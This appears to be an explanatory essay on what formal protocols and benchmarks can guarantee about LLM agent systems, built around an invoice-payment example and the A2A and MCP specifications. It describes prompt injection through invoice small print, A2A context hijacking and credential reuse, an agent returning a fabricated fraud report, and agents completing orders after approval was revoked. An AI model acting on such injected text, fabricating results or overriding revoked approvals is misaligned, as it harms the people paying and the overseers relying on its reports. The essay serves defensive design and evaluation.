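# What formal protocols can guarantee about the reliability of systems of LLM agents

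## What a protocol guarantee is

A large language model (LLM) predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. An LLM agent runs such a model in a control loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out by calling a tool (a database, a mail server, a payment service), and the result goes back to the model as new text. The loop repeats until the task ends. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes agents this way and identifies the tool calls as the place where controls can act.

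Many tasks now involve several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. *Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao et al., 2026) describes networks in which specialised agents exchange information, delegate subtasks and negotiate outcomes without continuous human supervision. In an open ecosystem, the agents also have different owners and find one another through public registries, so nobody can inspect all the models involved. Two published specifications standardise these interactions, A2A for messages between agents and MCP for access to tools and data.

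Here, a protocol is a set of fixed rules, enforced by ordinary software, for what agents may send, sign, read, write or execute. Unlike these rules, a model's output can vary between runs of the same request, and text from third parties can steer it.

For example, a supplier's agent sends a buyer a bill for $10,000 and names a bank account. The buyer's agent compares the bill with the order and the delivery record. An approver, either a person or another agent, signs an approval for that amount and account. A payment tool, ordinary software with access to the buyer's bank, then transfers the money. The buyer controls neither the model behind the supplier's agent nor its instructions. Yao and colleagues illustrate the danger with a message containing an instruction to wire $480,000 to an "updated" vendor account and a claim that the chief financial officer has already approved. Such a message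 can satisfy every formatting rule.

### A conditional statement about every execution

The vocabulary for guarantees comes from the theory of concurrent programs. An execution is the sequence of states through which a system passes. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, work from these definitions. A guarantee adds assumptions to them:

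*If assumptions A hold, then every execution of the system has property P.*

"Every" includes rare executions and those an attacker has arranged, whereas a success rate on a sample of tasks supports at best a statistical bound. "If" is just as important, because the guarantee doesn't apply where A fails, however good the proof.

A safety property, one of the two basic kinds of property, requires that a specified bad event never happen. This technical sense is narrower than safety in general. Alpern and Schneider define it precisely: every execution that violates the property has a finite initial part after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "No payment leaves without an approval" is a safety property because a violation occurs at an identifiable moment and a later refund does not remove it from the history.

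A liveness property says that a specified good event eventually happens. No finite record of a system's behavior can violate it, because the event could still happen later. For example, an invoice that is unpaid after ninety days doesn't violate "every valid invoice eventually gets paid", because the money could arrive on the ninety-first. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives a safety property for agents, that a transaction agent never invests before a planning agent has calculated the risk, and a liveness property, that every user request eventually gets a response.

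Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "the buyer pays each valid invoice exactly once" splits into the safety property "at most once" and the liveness property "eventually at least once". One proves safety by finding an invariant, a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. Proving liveness typically requires a measure of remaining work that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

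A requirement that something eventually happen becomes a safety property when it is given a deadline. "Paid within thirty days" is a safety property because anyone can see the violation on day thirty-one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes this point about availability, which becomes a safety property once someone fixes a maximum waiting time. Software that can only refuse actions still cannot enforce the deadline, because refusing actions does not stop time from passing.

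### Integrity, consistency and recoverability

Integrity means that only authorised parties change messages, approvals and data, and only in permitted ways. Suppose the approver signs for an account ending in 1107, but the payment tool receives an order for an account ending in 8832. Integrity has failed because somebody altered the order on the way. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed unauthorised modification as one of three kinds of security violation and noted that an intruder can change information without seeing it. David and colleagues apply the same idea to actions, requiring each effect to stay within the operator's scope, permitted kinds of action and budget.

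Consistency means that the agents' reads and writes of shared data obey a stated ordering rule. If two copies of the buyer's agent open the invoice record at the same moment, both can correctly read "unpaid" and order a payment, so that $20,000 leaves the account. Run-to-run consistency is a separate property, which describes how often an agent reaches the same verdict when the same check is repeated. Two agents with perfect run-to-run consistency can still pay twice.

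Recoverability means that after a failure the system can return to an acceptable state by undoing actions, compensating for them or withholding them. If the payment tool sends a transfer and crashes before recording it, the ledger still reads "unpaid" after the restart, although the money is gone. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor around LLM agents, distinguishes changes to stored state from effects on outside parties. A change to stored state can wait in a staging area, where the system can still discard it, but an effect on an outside party is irreversible once sent. In this example, the buyer can repair its own ledger, but getting the money back requires a refund, a form of compensation that depends on the supplier.

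### How a gate binds an unpredictable model

A gate is deterministic software that accepts or refuses an action before the action takes effect. For example, a gate in front of the payment tool could keep one list of approvals issued and another of approvals spent. Both lists start empty, before any payment has occurred.

1. Only the approver can add an approval to the issued list. Each approval names one invoice, one amount and one account, and is good for one use.
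2. When an agent proposes a payment, the gate looks for an issued, unspent approval that matches it exactly. If there is none, the gate refuses and nothing changes.
3. If there is one, the gate first moves it to the spent list and then calls the payment tool.
4. No other step in the system can make a payment.

The invariant is that every payment so far has its own approval, issued earlier and matching it exactly. This is true at the start because there are no payments. Neither an approval nor a refusal can make it false. An accepted payment uses up a matching approval that no earlier payment used, so the invariant remains true. By induction, it is true in every state the system can reach.

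In this proof, the model is only a source of proposals. The rules cover any payment it proposes, whether sensible, absurd or repeated many times, so the proof holds even if the model is inaccurate, dishonest or replaced by a different one.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, prove a theorem of this form for a working monitor: every protected call has passed the other policy checks and has consumed an unused approval, issued earlier in the same task, for exactly that operation and those arguments. The matching is so strict that if an agent recomputes a document and gets identical text, the old approval no longer applies, because the new copy has a new identity. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same induction for security invariants in general. David and colleagues state that their theorem holds even if the agent is prompt-injected, backdoored or only pretending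 to be aligned.

Yao and colleagues are sceptical of checks "bolted on" to a system whose underlying rules still permit unsafe states. They want the rules themselves to lead from safe states only to safe states, whatever action an agent takes. A gate also gives the combined system this property if it decides correctly, acts before an action takes effect and cannot be bypassed, since an unsafe proposal then leaves the state unchanged. Their worry is better read as a fair doubt about whether real monitors meet those conditions.

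### What the proof takes for granted

Much of the guarantee depends on Rule 4. It is an instance of complete mediation, the principle that every consequential action must pass through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle the primary underpinning of a protection system and extended it beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. If the buyer's agent can open the bank's website in a browser that remembers the password, the buyer can lose the money even though the theorem about the gate remains true. The gate's position also matters. David and colleagues note that hooks in an operating system's kernel do not by themselves reveal the kind of web request inside an encrypted connection, so a gate at that level could detect a connection to the bank but miss the amount.

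The trusted components are the parts of a system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the invoice, they include the gate, the two lists, the software that issues approvals and the payment tool, which must pay exactly what the gate checked. Shivakumar and colleagues list similar components for their monitor, including the code that translates policies and carries messages between its parts. When they registered one batch tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor let through a deletion that nobody had declared. Their proofs also assume one call at a time. Without that assumption, two simultaneous requests might both use the same approval.

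Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping such mechanisms small. An error that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, so people have to find it by inspection, which requires a mechanism small enough to read through. An LLM is far too large for that, but the proof about the gate does not rely on the LLM.

Prompt injection is the most familiar reason to want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The term refers to text in a document, message or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an invoice might say in small print that the bank details have changed and that payment should go to the account ending in 8832. The buyer's agent may follow this instruction and propose the payment. A gate that checks payments for approval will refuse it because that account has no approval, regardless of the agent's reason for proposing it.

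### What an approved payment can still get wrong

The same line of small print can also deceive the approver. An LLM agent or a tired person may sign for the false account, and the gate will then accept the payment. Shivakumar and colleagues state that their monitor checks whether an approval exists and gets used up, not whether the reviewer judged well. A compromised directory can also supply a wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule exactly. And no rule about signatures can establish that the goods arrived.

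Adding a second approver helps only in part. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two separately held keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat them. But if both approvers read the same forged delivery note, that one forgery can deceive them both.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler gap in its own voting protocol. Eight honest agents judged whether the evidence supported a claim and split five to three for "insufficient". Two Byzantine agents (agents that may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously) then voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and five votes met the required quorum, so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's view. The theorems were all correct but did not cover this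 case. The repair took four lines of code.

The other gap concerns liveness. Schneider showed that a mechanism that only watches execution and stops it can enforce only safety properties, and that ruling out further executions never violates a safety property. A gate that refuses every payment therefore satisfies "no unapproved payment". Even a sensible gate can delay a legitimate payment. In the design of Shivakumar and colleagues, a failed call still consumes its approval. If the bank's server times out, the buyer cannot pay twice on one signature, but the supplier may have to wait for a new one.

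Little is known about how much this matters in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. It reports one experiment on customer-service-style transactions in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study that has not been independently replicated, so the figures may not carry over to invoices, but their direction is what one would expect from Schneider's result.

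### Proof, exhaustive check and experiment

A mathematical proof can cover executions of any length and any text the model might produce, but it applies to a mathematical description of the system. Proof assistants such as Lean, which Shivakumar and colleagues and David and colleagues both use, check each step of the proof and so remove most doubt about the reasoning. They cannot confirm that the description matches the deployed software. David and colleagues separate confidence in the reasoning from confidence in this match, and Lean's acceptance of a proof supports only confidence in the reasoning.

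In an exhaustive check, usually called model checking, a computer visits every state that a finite model can reach. For the invoice, the model might include three bills, two approvers and the outcomes "paid" and "failed", and the computer would try every sequence of up to eight steps. If it finds a violation, it reports the exact sequence that produced it, which makes the violation easy to study. This search would miss a fault that needs nine steps, or one that depends on an outcome nobody listed, such as a transfer that succeeds after the tool has reported failure. The analyser that Shivakumar and colleagues built also looks for useful completions. If it finds neither a violation nor a way to finish the task, as with a gate that refuses everything, it returns the verdict "vacuous".

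An experiment runs actual software, including parts that a proof assumes to be correct. One unapproved payment in a test refutes a guarantee, provided its assumptions held. A thousand clean runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attacker can write an invoice unlike any of those tested. Experiments are most useful for checking whether a model matches the system it describes. Shivakumar and colleagues modelled a message quota from Dyad, an open-source app builder, and then ran Dyad's own quota functions with stand-ins for its database and clock. The model's limits matched Dyad's for successful messages. But Dyad also refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it over time, which their model did not, so they restricted their result to successful messages sent one after another within a fresh quota window.

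## What benchmark scores show about reliability

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for grading the results. An agent's accuracy, or average success rate, is the share of the tasks it completes correctly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer, reads a policy and calls tools that change the database of a shop or an airline. Software then compares the database with the only end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent's messages contained the required facts, such as the amount of a refund.

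Accuracy estimates the chance that the agent will succeed on a task drawn at random from the same collection, under the same conditions. If a buyer's agent handles 90 of 100 test invoices correctly, 90% is a sensible estimate of its chance of handling a similar invoice correctly. This does not guarantee success, and it does not show how bad a failure would be. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accuracy counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file the same way. For the buyer, rejecting a valid invoice may take only an email to fix, while paying a false account costs $10,000, but each counts as one failure in the 100 tests.

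### Succeeding on every attempt

Accuracy also hides whether an agent fails on particular tasks or fails now and then on all of them. To separate the two, Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If p is the chance of success on one task, the chance of k successes in a row is p multiplied by itself k times, so

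pass^k = the average of pᵏ over all tasks.

Consider two agents that both have an accuracy of 90%.

- Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.
- Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8⁸ (about 0.17), or about 58%.

An agent that always succeeded on 90% of the tasks and always failed the rest would have both an accuracy and a pass^8 of 90%. For a given accuracy, pass^k is lowest when the failures are spread evenly over the tasks.

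In practice p is unknown, and testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, that is 6 out of 10 pairs, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The better-known pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several candidate solutions and keep the best, but it is a poor measure for payments, because the first attempt moves the money.

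In the first τ-bench results, from 2024, GPT-4o was one of the leading models. It solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks quite reliably and others badly.

Pass^k describes k attempts at the same task, so it can mislead a buyer, who mostly receives different invoices. If eight invoices arrive at random from the same mix, agents A and B have the same 43% chance of getting all eight right, because only the average success rate matters for fresh tasks. B's advantage is that its failures all fall in one half of the work, so a buyer who can recognise that half can send those invoices to a person.

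### What 300 clean runs support

Suppose the buyer tests its agent on 300 invoices and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each has probability q of failing, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9% at q = 1% and smaller at any higher q. An agent with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the test supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. The confidence level describes how often the test would mislead, not the probability that the true rate is below 1%. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how likely different failure rates were before the test.

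As a general rule, n runs without a failure support a failure rate below roughly 3/n, so 300 such runs support a rate below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a batch of 100 invoices would more likely than not contain a failure. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a year should expect about 100 failures at that rate, which the 300 clean tests don't rule out.

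### Where the assumptions break

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones, and that nobody chooses inputs to make the agent fail. Each of these assumptions can be false in ordinary use.

Runs are not independent if the tester repeats a few tasks many times. If the 300 runs were 30 invoices tried ten times each, and the agent always gave the same result on the same invoice, the test would provide only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 9.5%. This seriously restricts what small benchmarks can show. Rabanser and colleagues use 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Even a perfect score on all 26 would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 11%, and that generously assumes the tasks are a random sample of an airline's real requests.

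Systems of several agents add dependence of their own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection. They identify six ways in which such systems fail, even when a single organisation controls every agent:

- errors cascade from one agent to the next;
- messages lose information, or agents misread them or go round in loops;
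- agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs;
- agents conform to one another's mistakes;
- an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants;
- agents pursue goals that are reasonable individually and harmful together.

Shared models are a source of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several agents fail together. Two approvers that each miss 5% of false bank accounts would both miss only one in 400 if their errors were independent, but one in 20 if the same accounts fooled both. Testing the approvers separately would not reveal the difference, because their individual scores are the same in both cases. Reid and colleagues' list is a guide to what analysts should look for, but it does not measure how often each failure occurs.

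The operational profile, the mix of tasks a system meets in use, can also differ from the mix in the test. Suppose an agent handles 99% of ordinary invoices correctly but only 60% of those that announce new bank details. If a tenth of the test invoices announce new details, its test accuracy is about 95%. If the buyer then takes on many new suppliers and the share rises to 30%, accuracy falls to about 87% although the agent has not changed. The system's environment can change too. Rabanser and colleagues mention migrated databases, changed data formats and updated tool libraries, and recommend repeating tests over time because performance can decline unnoticed.

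The calculation is least reliable when there is an adversary. Suppose that one in 1,000 wordings of an invoice leads the agent to accept a false account. Random testing would rarely find such a wording. But an attacker with access to a similar agent could try 3,000 wordings privately, with about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and send only that one. The failure rate could then be close to 100% instead of one in 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial attacks from their measurements, and the clean-run bound does not cover them either.

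### Princeton's reliability measurements

Within those limits, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most detailed attempt covered here to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and injected faults such as failed tool calls.

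Run-to-run consistency in this scheme combines three things: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions, and use similar amounts of time and money. For the outcome, a task with success rate p receives a score of (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, outcome consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy.

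Predictability measures how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the two, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* continues the study online. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figures below come from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and *Provider* page for Google.

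| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Run-to-run consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench airline | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench airline | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench airline | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
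| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The differences in accuracy on the 26 airline tasks are too small to rank the models, since each task is worth almost four percentage points. The drop in GPT-5.5's run-to-run consistency, from 0.84 in structured customer service to 0.61 in open-ended work, is more informative. It shows that a score from one setting doesn't transfer to the other.

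Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This holds better for some measures than for others. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an overall reliability of 0.81, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.89. The newer model closed almost half of the remaining distance to a perfect score in accuracy and about two fifths of it in reliability, so reliability lagged only slightly. But consistency of outcome rose only from 0.795 to 0.829, about a sixth of the remaining distance. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

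A predictability score alone does not show whether an agent can tell which tasks it failed. An agent that is right 79.5% of the time and always reports 79.5% confidence would score about 0.84, almost the same as GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. A second measure is how often an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 0.52. A buyer that used Gemini's confidence to choose which payments a person should review would do little better than choosing them at random.

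Robustness looks better, but the averages hide the drop in accuracy that rewording a request can cause. Most models cope well with the injected faults and altered formats. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.84 for reworded instructions on the airline tasks, which means its accuracy fell from about 82% to about 69% when the same request was worded differently. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy in this test.

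The measurements have also had faults. An early formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four out of five. On GAIA, agents could reach a file containing the answers or find copies of the answers online, until Princeton blocked access to both. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the 26 verified ones. That 19-point difference is as large as the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

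Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one control program for each, and that others might weight the scores differently. I trust any single overall score less than the pattern that accuracy, steadiness and self-knowledge do not improve together.

### When the result is right and the procedure is wrong

An agent can reach the correct final state while breaking a rule, which is sometimes called corrupt success. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in their benchmark. Its airline and shop policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before certain changes. If the agent returns an item without asking, and the customer did want to return it, the final database is correct and the agent receives full marks.

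*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the invoice case. A procurement agent learns that someone has revoked the approval for an order, but completes the order anyway. A grader that checks only whether the goods were ordered would count this as a success. The record of approvals can also be entirely correct, because the agent's error was to complete the order after learning that the approval had been revoked.

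Yu and colleagues tested how much evidence a grader needs to notice such faults. They took 398 pairs of executions, one that fulfilled a duty and one that violated it. They removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether the agent had received a message or whether a repair had lasted until the deadline. In 328 pairs the two records became identical, so no grader, however capable, could tell the violation from compliance. Restoring the evidence made 321 of those pairs distinguishable again.

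Annotators also reviewed 360 execution logs that had not been constructed for the study and found a violated duty in 43 (12%). The most common kind was an unsupported assumption, such as promising shipment after a failed stock check. One of the three log sources contained only failed tasks, so 12% is not the share of successful runs that violated a duty. How often agents get the right result by forbidden means is still unknown.

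Rabanser and colleagues approach the same problem by having a language model read the full transcript and look for broken rules, such as changes without authorisation or wrong amounts. For GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, it found violations in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Multiplying frequency by severity and subtracting from 1 gives a safety score of 0.96, which looks reassuring despite these violations. They keep this score out of their overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide rare but severe failures. Across all models, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. The judging model can also make mistakes.

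A protocol can prevent some of these violations. "No return before the customer confirms" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it if the confirmation arrives in a form that software can check, such as a button press linked to that return. The revoked approval needs an additional rule, because the payment gate described earlier would accept it unless revocation also removed it from the issued list.

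### The model or the surrounding software?

A system's reliability may come from the model or from the software around it, and one score for the whole system cannot show which. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tried to separate the two by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They used a simulated settlement whose inhabitants draw water, mine ore and haul goods. Every attempted action goes to a central ledger, a permanent record kept by ordinary software, which accepts the action or refuses it with a reason. Before the experiments, they named five properties that the ledger should preserve: there is one accepted history, every invalid action is refused with a stated reason, duties can be recovered from the record, no work is counted twice, and no false claim of completion is accepted.

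In one experiment, the researchers replaced the original inhabitants, which were conventional programs, with agents running on a single LLM, DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five properties held in the twelve LLM runs, including three in which the researchers killed the agents partway through a task and restarted them with no memory. Other behaviour changed a great deal. In quiet conditions, the LLM agents completed 321 to 429 accepted actions per run, compared with 16 to 18 for the original programs. When another party had reserved a resource, the original programs kept trying about 41 times per run, while the LLM agents gave up after one to three attempts.

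Another experiment gave the original inhabitants a false report that a batch of goods existed. Those set to trust the source tried to act on the report roughly 900 times per run, while those set to distrust it never did. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts, so the false report never entered the accepted history, but the attempts still wasted most of a simulated week's effort.

For the properties that the ledger enforced, reliability came from the surrounding software, while productivity and the handling of refusals varied with the agents. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because Marsden and colleagues designed the ledger to preserve those five properties and would have been surprised by any other result. They answer that databases are also designed to preserve certain properties and still need to be tested under load. That is fair, but the study did not test every check under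 load. The LLM agents made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty and every one was true, so the check against false claims never had to refuse anything. The study also covers only one simulated world and one LLM, and no agent was trying to find a way around the ledger.

The surrounding software can itself cause errors when it judges evidence. Putting a decision into fixed software makes it repeatable, but not necessarily correct. In a separate part of the study, a software tribunal decided who or what had caused a mine face to collapse. A single rule about recording where evidence came from reduced false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 cases of sabotage. When the experimenters corrupted that record, false accusations rose about tenfold, but the tribunal issued as many verdicts as before and its routine checks did not detect the problem.

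Benchmarks measure whether an agent completes useful work correctly, which most protocol proofs don't establish. For example, the gate that refuses everything would fail every τ-bench task that requires a change to the database. The proof about the payment gate is the same whether the agent behind it resolves 60% or 80% of requests, so a buyer choosing between those two agents needs the benchmark.

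## What the A2A and MCP specifications guarantee

The payment gate and the ledger in the earlier examples each belong to one organisation, which can set its own rules. Agents of different companies share only the rules of a published specification, which programmers have to implement in software. Any guarantee the specification offers therefore assumes first that every party's software follows it.

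The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Connecting ten agents to twenty tools can take up to 200 separate connectors, but a shared standard reduces this to 30 adapters, one for each agent and each tool. An MCP server can offer tools (functions the agent may call), resources (data it may read) and prompts (reusable templates). The buyer in the invoice example might run one server for its invoice records and another for its payment tool.

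The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets a client agent find a remote agent, often at another company, and delegate a task to it. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation in June. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes opaque execution as a design principle, meaning that agents exchange declared capabilities and results without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the client from seeing what the remote agent does with the client's data.

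The current A2A specification is version 1.0.0, which the overview page *A2A Protocol* dates to 12 March 2026. MCP is changing faster. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 revision that added asynchronous operations and a way to identify servers. By mid-2026 the community was reviewing a release candidate for another major revision, in which the core protocol no longer keeps state between requests.

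Both specifications state their requirements using the standard terms of internet engineering. "Must" means that compliance requires something, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, and "may" means that something is optional. If we assume only that an implementation complies, only the "must" requirements can support a guarantee about it.

MCP guarantees little that protects a payment. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) extracts 37 clauses on behaviour and security from the MCP documents. Servers must sanitise tool output and reject unauthorised requests, but asking for the user's consent, logging events and letting access tokens expire are only recommended. A developer with a reason to skip the consent step could therefore build software that complies with MCP and still pays the $10,000 without asking anyone. The buyer's own gate has to block unapproved payments.

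### One A2A task from start to finish

Suppose the buyer hires an accounting firm whose agent compares invoices with delivery records. Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A interaction into six stages.

1. **Discovery.** The buyer's agent downloads the firm's Agent Card, a structured text file at a fixed web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must contain a name, a description, a version, the available connections, the agent's capabilities, its input and output formats, and a list of skills. Login methods and signatures are optional fields. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that clients should check a signature when there is one.
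2. **Authentication.** The buyer's agent logs in by a method named on the card, such as an access token or a certificate. The credentials belong to the connection and identify only the immediate caller.
3. **Initiation.** The buyer's agent sends a message asking for a check of the invoice. Every request must carry the protocol version. A guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts A2A, explains that a missing version number means 0.3, not the latest version. The firm's agent either replies at once or opens a task, a record with a state of its own.
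4. **Execution.** The firm's agent works on the task. The buyer's agent asks for updates, receives them as a continuous stream, or gets a notification.
5. **Interruption.** This stage is optional. The firm's agent can pause to request more information or a new authorisation, and it can do so any number of times.
6. **Termination.** The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

Under A2A, a task belongs to the authenticated client that created it, and servers must check authorisation for every operation on a task. If all servers comply, no outsider can cancel the buyer's task or read its result through these operations, which is a safety property in the technical sense. However, the "completed" status is only the firm's own report, and none of the six stages requires evidence that its agent opened the delivery records.

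### Eleven weaknesses that remain under full compliance

Lotfi and colleagues asked what an attacker can still do when all parties follow every "must" and "should" in the specification and switch on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. The attacker is an ordinary participant who logs in properly and sends only valid messages. Any attack that succeeds under these conditions points to a gap in the specification rather than a programming error.

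Language models first broke the specification into 929 short formal statements, which the researchers checked against the original text. Only 283 of them described a state or a change of state. The researchers used these to build a finite-state machine, which lists the states an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. After removing duplicates, they had 37 states and 76 transitions. A language model then searched the state machine for attacks. After a separate attempt to refute each one, three of the researchers reviewed those that remained.

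The paper reports eleven confirmed weaknesses. Two concern liveness, because agents can delegate to one another in a circle and wait forever, and a paused task has no time limit. The paper examines three others in detail.

Conversation contexts have no owner. A server can keep a history across several tasks under a context identifier, which lets the accounting agent use earlier invoices and approvals. Suppose another of the firm's customers learns the buyer's identifier and opens a new task under it. The server checks that the task and the context match, but no rule requires it to check who created the context. Its reply to the intruder can use the buyer's business data, and the intruder's messages become part of the history that the agent uses for the buyer's next invoice. Identifiers that are hard to guess make this less likely but do not replace an access check. Lotfi and colleagues propose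 that the server record each context's creator and refuse everyone else unless the creator has agreed to share it.

When a task passes through several agents, the identity of the agent making a request gets lost. Suppose the accounting firm's agent delegates part of the check to a subcontractor, whose agent turns to a freight company. The freight company's agent needs a login for the delivery records, and its request travels back along the chain to the buyer. The request appears to come from the accounting firm, because the protocol has no field for the agent that made it or for the chain of agents it came through. A dishonest subcontractor can keep and reuse the credentials that pass through it. The proposed fix is a signed token that names the original client and every agent in the chain, together with credentials that work only for their intended recipient.

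Agents declare their own skills. The firm's card might advertise "invoice fraud detection", and a signature on the card would confirm who published it but not that the agent has the skill. A dishonest agent could accept the buyer's invoices, copy the data and return a fabricated report of no fraud without breaking any protocol rule. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party sign a statement about each skill, which clients would have to verify before delegating sensitive work. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee how the agent behaves on a particular task.

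For each of these three weaknesses, the researchers also wrote a small formal model that included A2A's existing protections. The checking software found a violation in every model, and adding the proposed rule removed it. This supports the repairs, at least within the models.

The search itself was less reliable. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the automated check accepted 16. The human reviewers upheld 11 of these, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. Precision was therefore 73.3% (11 of 15 distinct findings). Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found. That score is possible only if the share is 100%. This can be true of the 17 candidates, but nobody knows how many weaknesses the search never proposed. When the researchers tested their method on 14 protocols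 with known state machines, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so it would miss an attack that runs through an unrecovered transition.

Even so, building the map seems to have been worthwhile. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification's text, it proposed nine attacks, and they rejected all nine.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the context and identity weaknesses to the A2A maintainers and proposed repairs. The project's Technical Steering Committee is working with them on the specification, but the researchers have not yet reported any adopted changes.

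### Breaches of a specification and requirements that researchers added

In March 2026, Zheng and Zhang proposed eleven conditions that they think any agent protocol should satisfy, such as verifiable identities, explicit consent, complete audit records and the revocation of credentials when a session closes. They expressed each condition as an invariant and used a model checker to test it against models of five protocols: MCP, A2A, ANP, ACP and the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents. The model checker found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and invariant.

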